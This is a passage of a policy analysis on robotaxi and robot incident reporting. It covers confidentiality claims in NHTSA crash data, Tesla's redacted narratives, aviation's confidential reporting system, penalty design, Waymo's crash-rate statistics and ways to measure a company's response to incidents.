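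Small makers must fill in the same forms as large ones with fewer staff. Liu would scale compliance costs to the size of the deployment, the sector and the risk, so that a small experiment does not carry the burden of a national rollout. The European Union already lets smaller companies provide simplified technical documentation. That is sensible for routine data, but size is a poor reason to excuse an injury report, because a falling 60 kg robot can do the same harm whatever the size of its maker. An incomplete first report, which Article 73 permits, would keep the immediate task small, and a maker that cannot manage even that after its robot has put somebody in hospital is probably not ready to sell robots for use in homes. Early reports from small makers are also especially useful because these companies may have less experience of what goes wrong in homes.

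## What is made public and what stays confidential

Most incident reports go to a regulator, and other people may see only part of them or nothing. Four audiences need different parts of this information, and some need it sooner than others.

| Audience | What it needs | How soon | Usual source in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency services and local government | The machine's position, whether it may move and how to move it; later, a record of any delay to crews | Seconds or minutes; the record within days | The operator's phone line and first responder plan |
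| Regulator | Who was hurt, whether other machines share the fault, and the raw data | Hours for an alert, days for the facts | Federal and state reports |
| People harmed | The operator's name, and the recordings of their own case | Days | Police, insurers and lawsuits |
| Public | What happened, and what the operator changed | Weeks | NHTSA's monthly data and the news |

Crews at the scene cannot wait for a report. Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* gives them a 24-hour telephone number and describes a two-way device in the car that reaches the same support staff. Tesla asks callers to have ready their name, agency and badge number, the car's location, and its licence plate or vehicle identification number. Crews that have read this beforehand may avoid a delay like the one that a request for identification caused at the Dallas gas explosion.

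Injured people and their families are in the weakest position, because the federal crash order does not require a company to give them anything, and they often have to sue. *Tesla Told To Disclose Reported Events In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* (Minsky, 2026) describes a case over a crash that killed a driver and a 19-year-old passenger. In July 2026 a Florida judge upheld a special magistrate's order requiring a limited disclosure, under which a Tesla engineer must disclose all publicly reported incidents in an internal database.

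### How a company claims confidentiality

A company may ask NHTSA to keep three fields of a federal crash report out of the public data: the version of the driving system, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. The agency itself removes personal details, including the last six digits of the vehicle identification number.

Companies that want incident data kept confidential can rely on Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects confidential commercial information. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) is a typical claim. On 9 March the company wrote to NHTSA's chief counsel about data on eight reported incidents, asking the agency to protect everything marked as confidential in the submission.

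Once a company has properly filed a confidentiality claim, NHTSA withholds the information until the chief counsel rules on the claim. The agency's guide to the data gives no deadline for the ruling, so a narrative can stay hidden even if nobody has examined the claim. In a June 2026 letter released by Senator Markey's office (2026), Markey and Senator Richard Blumenthal asked why NHTSA let Tesla redact its crash details. They noted that the agency appears to have the power to reject such claims but does not appear to use it against Tesla.

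### Tesla's 17 crash accounts

Until May 2026, Tesla was the only company that redacted every narrative in its reports on automated driving systems, according to *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* from the electric-vehicle news site Electrek. Outsiders could count the crashes, and Fortune (2026) found 14 in roughly 800,000 miles, but they could not read how the crashes had happened. In May 2026, Tesla refiled its old reports without the confidentiality claim.

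Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*, sorts the 17 accounts by who or what made contact.

| Type of crash | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Another road user hit the Tesla | 8 | An SUV rolled into it at a red light; a bus's bicycle rack scraped it |
| The Tesla made contact under its own software | 7 | It reversed into an electrical pole; it clipped a trailer hitch |
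| The Tesla made contact under a remote driver | 2 | It hit a metal fence; it hit a construction barricade |

The middle group overstates the software's faults a little, since it includes one case where a dog ran into the road and another where a car touched a kerb after a puncture. Still, the accounts changed the meaning of the bare data in both directions. In the only crash that sent anyone for hospital treatment, an SUV hit the Tesla from behind as the Tesla crept forward at 2 mph, and the safety monitor later reported pain. From the bare data, this had looked like the worst of the 17 crashes. A remote employee was driving the car that hit the fence, according to the narrative, though the crash had looked like an error by the automated system.

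These are Tesla's own accounts, and they are short. None of the versions that Electrek and Alvarez reproduce includes the time between a request for help and the remote driver's response. A regulator would need that time to judge the response.

Tesla has continued to publish its robotaxi narratives. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from September 2026, in which a car drove over a pothole in Dallas at 29 mph and a passenger reportedly sought medical care afterward. Publication lets people outside NHTSA check a narrative against the report's other data, which they could not do if Tesla redacted it. Electrek (2026) noticed that Tesla wrote in a June report that its car "came to a stop" before an SUV reversed into it, while the data field for the car's movement read "Backing".

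Tesla does not appear to have explained its change of policy, which covers only part of its reporting. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla still redacted the narrative in virtually all of its nearly 4,000 reports on driver-assistance crashes, which make up about 85% of the industry's total. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted almost none of theirs. Lambert still identifies some of the fatal crashes by matching the city, vehicle and time in Tesla's reports with local news. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November Tesla answered 21 questions from NHTSA about the Cybercab, its purpose-built robotaxi, but that the public version of its answers contained no information.

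### The case for secrecy

Tesla opposed the release of driver-assistance crash data in a lawsuit that *The Washington Post* brought to obtain it. According to Electrek's *Tesla admits it would ‘suffer financial harm’*, the company argued that competitors could count the crashes for each version of its hardware and software and work out how fast it was improving. Eddie Gates, Tesla's director for field reliability engineering, added that rivals could learn how the company collects and studies crash data, and could use the weaknesses of its features to improve their own.

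The argument for confidentiality is strongest for version numbers. Sorting crashes by version would tell a competitor something about Tesla's progress, but it would also help outsiders notice an update that had made the cars more dangerous, which makes version numbers one of the most useful fields for safety. The argument is weak for most narratives, because a rival learns very little from reading that a truck drove into the back of a Tesla at a stop sign. If a narrative reveals how the software reached a decision, the company could redact that sentence and leave the rest.

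Waymo, Zoox, Avride and May Mobility published detailed crash narratives throughout the period in which Tesla redacted its own, and none of them is known to have lost a technical advantage as a result. This is good evidence that a robotaxi business can survive publishing crash narratives, but not that it could survive publishing all its operating data, because companies that publish narratives still keep other information secret. Waymo, for instance, withheld its staffing ratio and how long its cars were stopped after the San Francisco blackout.

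On 25 March 2026 a federal judge let NHTSA withhold Tesla's driver-assistance narratives and version numbers. The competitors' openness made no difference, because the judge considered how Tesla customarily treats the information, not how the industry does, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026). The newspaper had pointed out that drivers can see the software version in their own cars, but the judge thought that a list covering all reported crashes was different. The judge also gave weight to NHTSA's habit of granting Tesla's requests, because Tesla had come to rely on it.

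NHTSA won only part of the case. *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the judge was not convinced that disclosing whether the cars were within their designed operating conditions would cause harm. NHTSA did not justify redacting other manufacturers' information either. An earlier ruling, summarised in the Department of Justice's *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025), had also let the agency withhold commercial information about Tesla.

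The judge's test may be right for a public-records law, but as safety policy it perversely gives a company that has always hidden its crashes a better claim to keep hiding them. NHTSA could weaken such claims in future by announcing in its crash order that it will publish narratives by default.

### Confidential reports in aviation

Companies file mandatory reports, usually after something has gone wrong. American aviation also has a voluntary system that collects reports of mistakes and near misses from individuals. It grew out of a crash in December 1974, when TWA Flight 514 descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Some weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake on the same approach. That airline had warned its own pilots, but Flying's *ASRS* explains that the industry had no common way to share such warnings.

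The FAA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System the following year and chose NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to run it. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), anyone may report a hazard, including pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers. Drone operations have a separate form.

A report passes through these steps:

1. The reporter completes a form with a detachable identification strip.
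2. NASA screens the report for crimes and accidents. It refers crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the reporter's identity attached.
3. For all other reports, NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy.
4. Analysts remove anything that could identify the people involved. NASA (2021) includes company names in this.
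5. NASA sends urgent hazards to the FAA and publishes its findings.

The FAA promises not to seek the reports or use them for enforcement, apart from those about crimes and accidents. If it learns of a reported violation from another source, it may record the violation but will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence, provided that the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, and was the person's first in five years. The reporter must also have filed within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

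This protection is a strong incentive to file. *NASA ASRS Reports*, by the pilots' association AOPA, acknowledges that pilots often file to qualify for it. Only the person named on the strip is protected, so a captain cannot file on a first officer's behalf. Gilbert (2007) writes that NASA also wants separate reports because several accounts of one event give a fuller picture.

There is little evidence that the system prevents accidents. The FAA asserts that its effectiveness depends on the free flow of information and that no breach of confidentiality has occurred under NASA's management, but neither claim is a measurement of safety. The programme has covered the whole country since it began, so there is no comparison group. Airliners also acquired ground-proximity alarms at about the same time, and these could have contributed more than the programme to a fall in crashes into mountains.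 The number of reports cannot show whether flying has become safer, because it depends on how willing people are to file. The best argument for the system is that it gathers near misses that nobody has to report and that may otherwise stay unknown.

In a confidential reporting system like aviation's, a remote assistant for robotaxis could report giving a car bad advice that happened to cause no harm, or that the queue for help grows too long every Friday night. Aviation's model would need two changes. First, the protection would have to cover retaliation by employers, because pilots fear losing a licence that the FAA controls, while a remote assistant has more reason to fear dismissal. Second, the body that receives the reports might have to combine several similar events before publishing anything. There are so few robotaxi companies that removing names may not hide who was involved, since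 a city's residents may know whose car blocked the fire station.

### Rewarding reports and punishing concealment

Companies may also hide incidents because reporting them can increase the fine they expect to pay. Suppose an operator expects a $100,000 fine if the regulator learns of an incident, and sees a 20% chance of that happening without a report. Its expected fine is then $100,000 if it reports the incident and $20,000 if it doesn't.

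Cost of reporting = $100,000

Expected cost of hiding = 0.2 × $100,000 = $20,000

A company that cared only about money would keep quiet. The law could, however, cut the fine by 80% for a prompt and complete report and set it at $400,000 for deliberate concealment.

Cost of reporting = 0.2 × $100,000 = $20,000

Expected cost of hiding = 0.2 × $400,000 = $80,000

Without the discount, the fine for concealment would have to exceed $500,000 for honest reporting to be cheaper. Police notices, bystanders' videos and staff reports also help by making concealment more likely to be discovered.

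The discount should reduce only the penalty for the original mistake, not any penalty for faulty reporting. A company that promptly discloses a remote assistant's error could pay less for the error, but one that leaves out a fact its staff know, as Cruise did, should lose the entire discount. Aviation rules similarly exclude deliberate violations. The discount also should not limit what injured people can recover or stop the regulator from taking dangerous machines off the road, since neither is a punishment for reporting.

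### What independent investigators can obtain

Self-reports contain what the company noticed and chose to write down. The NTSB investigates transport accidents. It cannot write rules or impose fines, but it can inspect vehicles and records, issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath. It could have subpoenaed the two remote assistants whom Cruise's law firm was unable to interview.

The board's inquiry into the first pedestrian death caused by an automated test car produced findings that a crash form has no field for. In March 2018 an Uber car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, and that Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk. They also examined Uber's decisions, made long before the crash,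 to switch off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, to reduce the crew from two people to one, and to employ no dedicated safety manager.

The NTSB can also investigate incidents that the federal crash order does not cover, such as when a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus.

Companies that join NTSB investigations as "parties" supply engineers and data but are not allowed to release findings early. In April 2018 the board removed Tesla from its inquiry into a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, for publicly releasing information before investigators had checked it. Tesla said it had chosen to leave. Federal law keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies some reason to be frank.

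The NTSB investigates only a small fraction of road crashes, and its investigations are slow. It published preliminary facts about the Tempe crash after two months but took 20 months to determine the cause. Its recommendations are not binding. It also deals only with transport, so the CPSC would handle a case where a humanoid robot falls on someone at home. Unlike the NTSB, the CPSC regulates the companies it investigates.

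### Disclosure in stages

The scheme below separates the first alert from the later explanation and adds an independent public finding. Its deadlines are illustrative, though the five-day and 30-day limits are close to existing American and European ones.

| Stage | Deadline | Contents | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| First notice | 4 hours | Time, place and machine; known injuries; whether the scene is clear; who holds the data; what is still unknown | Regulator and local emergency services |
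| Fuller report | 5 days | Events in order, with times, including what remote staff saw and did; recordings | Regulator; injured people receive the recordings of their own case |
| Cause and remedy | 30 days | The fault, the machines that share it, and the correction | Regulator; the public receives this with the crash narrative |
| Public finding | 12 months, for deaths and serious injuries | An independent account of the incident and the response | Everyone |

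The time limits for the first two stages should start when any employee or contractor learns of the incident or when the crash record reaches the company's server, whichever comes first. That would settle the question NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla's late reports has left open.

First notices will sometimes be wrong, and companies must be able to correct them without embarrassment. Tesla's early reports on two of its Austin crashes recorded an air-bag deployment and a tow that had not happened, and the company later corrected both errors. NHTSA already gives each update a new version number, but the submission date in its public data is that of the first version, so it does not show when the company made a correction. The regulator should publish the date of every change, along with the earlier text and the reason. A company that corrects an honest error within five days of discovering it would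 pay no penalty. If the dates show that staff left out a fact they knew when they filed, the regulator would have grounds to investigate concealment.

Confidentiality claims need a deadline too. A company could mark the specific words it wants to protect and give a reason for each, and the regulator would publish them after 60 days unless it had upheld the claim. Names, medical details and recordings from inside a home should stay private even if the company makes no claim.

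## What fleet-wide safety statistics can and cannot show

Companies often answer criticism of a single incident by citing their overall crash rate. This answer deserves serious consideration, because a regulator who studied only bad incidents would learn nothing about the crashes that a safer driver avoided, which are the technology's main benefit. Waymo has the best evidence because it is the only American robotaxi company that regularly publishes how far its cars drive without a human driver.

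### The case for crash rates

Waymo's own researchers wrote its latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers on the same types of road in the same places. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured someone, set off an air bag or caused a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, which were 96% less frequent. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 87% to 99%.

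Waymo has since used the same methods on 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. The approximate intervals below account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for uncertainty in the human figures.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Air bag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
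| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

An independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), found a similar result. The three researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. They read 736 crash narratives from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this test, counting the doubtful ones, in about 50 million miles, which was 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had (interval 60% to 75%). The study is a preprint and its central judgement is subjective, but it does not rely on Waymo's choice of benchmark.

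Over 271 million miles, Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes, while average human drivers would have had about 1,023. Investigating a single incident could not have revealed this difference. Robotaxis also add traffic when they drive empty between customers, which offsets some of the safety benefit. At these rates, though, a fleet would have to drive more than five times the miles it replaced before total injury crashes rose.

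### How the human benchmark is built

The arithmetic is simple:

Waymo's rate = 182 ÷ 271.3 = 0.67 per million miles

Reduction = 1 − (0.67 ÷ 3.77) ≈ 82%

The human crash rate is hard to calculate. An analyst first has to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi that hits another car after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of those drivers. Because the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, dividing human crashes by human miles would make robotaxis look almost twice as bad as they are.

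Analysts must also allow for crashes that people never report. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes among human drivers go unreported and raises the human benchmark to account for them. Without that adjustment, its 82% reduction would be about 74%.

Location matters even more. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and calculates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues used police reports from the wider urban area, without adjusting for unreported crashes, and found 1.27. Waymo's cars have a 90% lower injury crash rate in the first comparison and a 76% lower rate in the second. Across all cities, the two methods give nearly the same reductions, 82% and 81%, even though their San Francisco benchmarks differ about fivefold.

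Both benchmarks include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so they reflect how people drive on average. That is the right comparison for estimating the effect on public health. A sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard. Teoh and colleagues caution that beating the average does not make a deployment "safe".

Empty cars complicate the injury figures because they have no occupants to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared human and driverless crashes above a set level of severity. Someone was injured in 66% of the human crashes and 28% of the driverless ones, but the second figure rose to 44% when Jang excluded empty vehicles. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its air bags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that air-bag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes. The two points are compatible, since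 Waymo's cars crash less often and some of their crashes cause no injuries because the car was empty.

### Zero deaths and the rule of three

A fleet with no deaths has not shown that its death rate is zero. If deaths occur independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−r × n). This chance falls to 5% when r × n is about 3, which gives the *rule of three*:

95% upper bound on the rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

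Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious injuries for three cities where its cars have had no crash that seriously injured or killed anyone. How much that figure means depends heavily on how many miles the cars have driven there.

| City | Miles driven | Upper bound, per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
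| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo's record in Los Angeles is strong evidence that its cars do better than human drivers. The Atlanta record does not rule out a worse crash rate than that of human drivers, because average human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the same distance.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to traffic deaths. At the time, there were about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States.

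Miles needed without a death = 3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million

At the time, 275 million miles looked unreachable. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have needed more than 12 years to cover that distance. At the end of June 2026, Waymo was less than four million miles short of it and, according to Waymo (2026), was driving over four million miles a week, so it should have passed 275 million in early July.

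That mileage is enough only if nobody has died. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, and with two, to about 578 million. The California Assembly paper counts two deaths in the crashes that all companies have reported since 2021, but it does not say whose cars were involved. Meeting the requirement would show only that the fleet was no worse than human drivers.

RAND's figure is also a national average that includes motorways and country roads. In the data that Teoh and colleagues collected for Waymo's cities, excluding motorways, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than RAND's partly because it counts every vehicle in a crash. At that rate, human drivers would average about six fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage, with a 6% chance of two or fewer. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare fatal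 crashes meaningfully.

### Why federal crash reports make poor statistics

Outsiders cannot repeat this exercise for other companies. NHTSA warns that companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, so its crash counts are not adjusted for exposure. It also cautions against assuming that the reports are statistically representative of all crashes. The California Assembly paper reports 927 crashes across the industry in twelve months, which could reflect dangerous cars or a lot of driving.

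Even counting crashes takes work. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, because companies file updates and several companies may report the same crash. They then excluded about a quarter of the incidents because the car was off the public road, a human was driving, or no real crash had happened, as when a car scraped its underside while entering a car park.

Jang found that individual data fields can mislead. Waymo enters "None" for the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered "Remote". An analyst who selected "None" for 2021 to 2024 would get 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's, and might think they represented the industry. Towing is also a misleading measure of severity. In 791 crashes only the automated car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other party's was. This is because operators tow any automated car that cannot resume driving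 itself, however slight the damage, not because the automated cars were hit harder.

NHTSA collects these reports to spot defects. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that compliance data, even when accurate, allow a fair comparison only if the analyst first matches the outcomes, exposure and driving conditions on both sides. They add that the company usually holds the best data for this and also has an interest in the result.

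In an April letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) asked for monthly mileage by location, one record per crash, and separate codes for remote driving and remote assistance. These changes would require little extra work from companies, since they already know how far their cars drive. IIHS president David Harkey supports Waymo's record but says in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) that the current system cannot continuously monitor a large expansion.

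### Changes that break a trend

A total that covers a company's whole history reacts slowly to bad news. Waymo pools all its software versions, because splitting the miles would leave too few crashes in each group to compare. Suppose a fleet has driven 200 million miles with 0.5 injury crashes per million, and an update then raises the rate to 2.0. After another 10 million miles, the overall rate is:

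(100 + 20) ÷ 210 = 0.57 per million miles

The new software is four times as dangerous as the old, but the published rate has risen by only 14%. A regulator would need separate figures for each major version to notice the change quickly, but Tesla has fought to keep version numbers secret.

A fleet's crash rate can also change because its routes change, even if its driving stays the same. By Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. If a fleet of average human drivers moved from an even split between the cities to 80% in Phoenix, its rate would fall by a third. Waymo's method corrects for this by adjusting the benchmark to where its cars drive, but a company's raw trend line includes no such correction. Waymo also leaves motorways out of its comparison because it has driven too few miles on them, so the results don't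 cover the roads from which California barred its cars in November.

Changes in reporting rules also make crash figures harder to compare over time. In June 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many crashes with less than $1,000 of damage. Teoh and colleagues had judged 78% of the earlier crashes in their sample too minor for a police report, so a sharp fall in the raw count after that date would be weak evidence that the vehicles had become safer. Counts of injuries and air-bag deployments should be less affected. The federal form also lacked a postcode field from June to September 2025, which makes crashes in those months harder to compare with local human driving. California's disengagement reports ended in 2026. People had often used them to rank companies, although the DMV had not designed them for that.

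### The dispute over Tesla's safety claims

Tesla's safety claims for Full Self-Driving are an example of a company choosing its own comparison without anyone checking it. Its finance chief reportedly said that a car using the system was "10x safer" than a human-driven one, and Elon Musk showed a chart claiming 85% fewer crashes. In the June 2026 letter released by Senator Markey's office, Markey and Blumenthal cited a Reuters investigation to argue that several choices had inflated these figures.

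The most serious problem was that Tesla, according to the letter, compared crashes that set off an air bag in its own cars with national data on crashes after which a vehicle was towed, a broader category. Suppose that two groups of drivers each have one air-bag crash and three tow-away crashes over the same distance. Comparing the first group's air-bag crashes with the second group's tow-away crashes would make the first group look 67% safer, even though the two are equally safe. The senators say that federal air-bag data were available.

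Tesla also compared its fairly new cars with the whole American fleet, which is older and has fewer safety features. This skews the comparison, but probably only modestly. Waymo cites an insurance study in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than recent models. Those figures imply that the recent models had about 20% fewer claims than human-driven vehicles in general, far less than a tenfold difference.

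The other two criticisms concern crashes missing from the statistics. Tesla attributes a crash to the system only if it was active within five seconds of impact, whereas the federal order uses 30 seconds. Tesla would therefore leave out a crash in which the driver took over six seconds before impact, though the driver may have been reacting to the software's mistake. A violent crash can also destroy the equipment that would have reported it, so the most severe crashes may be the most likely to go unreported.

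Even with better data, Full Self-Driving's crash rate would measure the software and the driver together, because a human must supervise it. Drivers also choose when to switch it on.

The letter presents the critics' side. It does not estimate how much each choice changed Tesla's result or show that the system is more dangerous than ordinary driving, but it does leave Tesla's claim unproved. Waymo's figures are more credible mainly because the company publishes its mileage and a list of the federal reports it counted, so others can recalculate the rates or choose a different benchmark. The senators want NHTSA to require companies to provide the data and methods behind any public safety claim.

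### Harm that never enters the crash rate

The cars that stalled during the San Francisco blackout, including those that held up an ambulance, affect a crash rate only if they were involved in a collision. If the patient's condition worsened while the ambulance waited, Waymo's injury figures would not include that harm.

Waymo counts crashes in which another vehicle hits a stalled robotaxi, but not those in which nobody touches its car, such as when two drivers collide while steering round it. Excluding these crashes keeps the comparison fair, because police data do not list untouched vehicles, but it omits one way a stopped car can hurt people. Crash rates also leave out near misses.

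A fall in the total can also conceal a shift in who gets hurt. If a fleet prevented 100 injuries to people in cars and caused 20 more to cyclists, the total would fall by 80 even though more cyclists were hurt. Waymo's figures show no such shift, with 86% fewer injury crashes involving cyclists and 93% fewer involving pedestrians. Teoh and colleagues found a cyclist crash rate 19% higher than that of human drivers, but the uncertainty interval ran from 62% lower to almost four times as high. Their estimate rested on three crashes, which are too few to contradict Waymo's figures.

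Harm from stoppages is harder to trace. A letter from San Francisco officials, quoted in the California Assembly paper, said reported breakdowns in the city had lasted from minutes to hours and clustered downtown, on bus and cycle routes, and on the streets with the most serious crashes. The officials thought most stops went unreported. Bus passengers and people waiting for an ambulance may therefore bear much of the harm from stalled cars, while the passengers inside benefit from a safer ride. A crash rate is not enough to compare that harm with that benefit.

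### Scrutiny and delay

A low crash rate is evidence that harm is rare, but it doesn't show how well a company responded to a particular incident or excuse a poor response. Waymo's 182 injury crashes are far fewer than human drivers would have had, but in each of them somebody was hurt and the company had to notice, call for help and tell the authorities what happened. Judging how well it did these things requires separate measures of response. Airlines also have very low death rates, and investigators still examine every fatal airliner crash.

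Regulators act on single incidents. NHTSA opened an investigation covering an estimated 3,067 Waymo vehicles after one of them struck a child near a school in January 2026. A single crash can reveal a fault that every car in the fleet shares, even though it is almost useless for estimating the fleet's crash rate.

The strongest objection to such scrutiny is that it may delay a technology that saves lives. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Waymo cites a later RAND study, which modelled early and late deployment and found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

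Based on Waymo's figures, its fleet drives four million miles a week and has about 12 fewer injury crashes in that time than average human drivers would have over the same distance. If a regulator grounded the fleet and its passengers travelled that distance in ordinary cars, there would be roughly 12 more injury crashes for each week the grounding lasted.

That is a good argument against suspending a whole fleet over one unlucky crash. It is much weaker against requiring a company to answer an ambulance crew, preserve its recordings or give a truthful account, since none of these takes a car off the road. Poor handling of incidents can also cause delay, as when Cruise lost its permits partly because of what it failed to tell the DMV. A regulator considering a suspension should still compare the injuries it would prevent with those it might cause, but only Waymo currently publishes enough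 mileage data for that comparison.

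## Judging a response one incident at a time

Cruise would have earned a high grade on speed alone because its remote assistants connected to the car within seconds, but its reports left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian. A fair grade covers the whole response, starting at the first sign of trouble and including whether the same failure happens again.

### Six measures and the records behind them

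| Measure | Definition | Record that proves it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection time | From onset to recognition | The machine's sensor log, checked against calls from outsiders |
| Time to a competent human | From the first request for help, by the machine or anyone at the scene, until someone who can see the scene and change what the machine does takes the case | Control-room log, matched with telephone records |
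| Correctness of the action | Whether each instruction was right, given what the person could see and know | The question, the images on the screen, the answer and the machine's next movement |
| Clearance time | From onset to a clear scene | The machine's position data and the emergency dispatcher's log |
| Completeness of the report | Whether the report contains every required fact that anyone at the company knew when it was filed | The report, compared with recordings and internal messages |
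| Recurrence | Whether the same kind of failure happens again after the company says it has fixed it | Later incidents by software version, and complaints from outsiders |

The second measure starts when anyone requests help, because a company could otherwise ignore a firefighter until the car sent a request. Whether an instruction was correct depends on what the assistant could see, not on the outcome, because harm can follow a sensible instruction and may not follow a reckless one.

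A report that omits any known injury, or any movement after a collision, should fail as a whole. Completeness should not be scored as a percentage, because if a form required 20 facts, a report that left out only the dragging of a pedestrian would score 95%.

### Why averages mislead

Suppose Operator A clears each of ten incidents in four minutes, while Operator B clears nine incidents in one minute each and the tenth in 31 minutes.

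Operator A's average = (10 × 4) ÷ 10 = 4 minutes

Operator B's average = (9 × 1 + 31) ÷ 10 = 4 minutes

| Measure | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Median, the middle value | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| 90th percentile, the time that nine in ten incidents do not exceed | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| Maximum | 4 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Incidents over ten minutes | 0 | 1 |

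Here the 90th percentile makes Operator B look better than Operator A, even though percentiles are the usual remedy for misleading averages. The result also depends on the software. Excel's standard formula interpolates between the ninth and tenth values and gives Operator B four minutes instead of one. NHS England's *Ambulance Quality Indicators* (2026), the rulebook for timing English ambulances, lets services use that formula. The choice of formula hardly matters for a service with thousands of calls a month, but it can matter for a robotaxi company, which may have only ten serious incidents a year in one city.

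When there are many incidents, a percentile reveals long waits. In June 2026, English ambulances took an average of 32 minutes 31 seconds to reach patients in Category 2, which covers potentially serious conditions. The 90th percentile was almost 67 minutes, according to NHS England's *AQI Statistical Note* (2026), so about one patient in ten waited longer. NHS England estimates the national percentile by taking a weighted average of the local ones. A company that combined its cities' percentiles this way could hide very long delays in one city, so it should publish each city's figure separately.

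The maximum shows the worst case but is unfair to large fleets, since a company with 1,000 incidents is more likely to have one freak delay than a company with ten. Reporting the share of incidents that exceed a fixed limit avoids this problem. NHS England's *Ambulance Response Programme Review* (2018) adopted a similar measure, the number of calls that took more than two or three times the 90th-percentile target. For driverless cars, the California DMV requires a safety case to give both the average and the maximum delay on the link between a car and its remote assistant. Giving both is sensible, though they cover only the network's delay and not the assistant's.

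#### Severity

None of these figures accounts for who was waiting. Suppose a regulator gives an incident that blocks an ambulance ten times the weight of any other, and each operator had one such incident. Operator A's weighted average is still four minutes, but Operator B's depends on whether its 31-minute incident was the one that blocked an ambulance.

If it was the one that blocked the ambulance: (9 × 1 + 10 × 31) ÷ 19 ≈ 16.8 minutes

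If it was another incident: (8 × 1 + 31 + 10 × 1) ÷ 19 ≈ 2.6 minutes

Operator B is therefore much worse than Operator A in one case and better in the other. The weight of ten is a value judgement, so the regulator should set it before seeing the data. The emergency services, not the operator, should decide whether an incident blocked them.

#### Abandoned calls

Suppose 100 emergency officials call a company's hotline. Staff answer 90 of the calls within 30 seconds, and the other ten callers hang up after two minutes on hold. The company can report 100% compliance if it leaves out the abandoned calls, but only 90% if it counts them as failures.

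English ambulance services leave abandoned calls out of their answering times. They also enter zero seconds when a call's arrival time is missing, which counts the call as answered instantly. For a robotaxi hotline, a call abandoned after the 30-second limit should count as a failure, and so should one with no recorded arrival time. A call abandoned after five seconds doesn't show whether the company would have answered within the limit, so the company could leave such calls out of the percentage and publish how many there were.

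The rules should also treat repeat calls about the same event as one incident. If a dispatcher calls five times about one stalled car, the time to reach a competent human should be measured from the first call. NHS England found signs that patients who faced long waits were calling again to ask when help would arrive, which could delay answers to new callers.

### How many calls prove compliance

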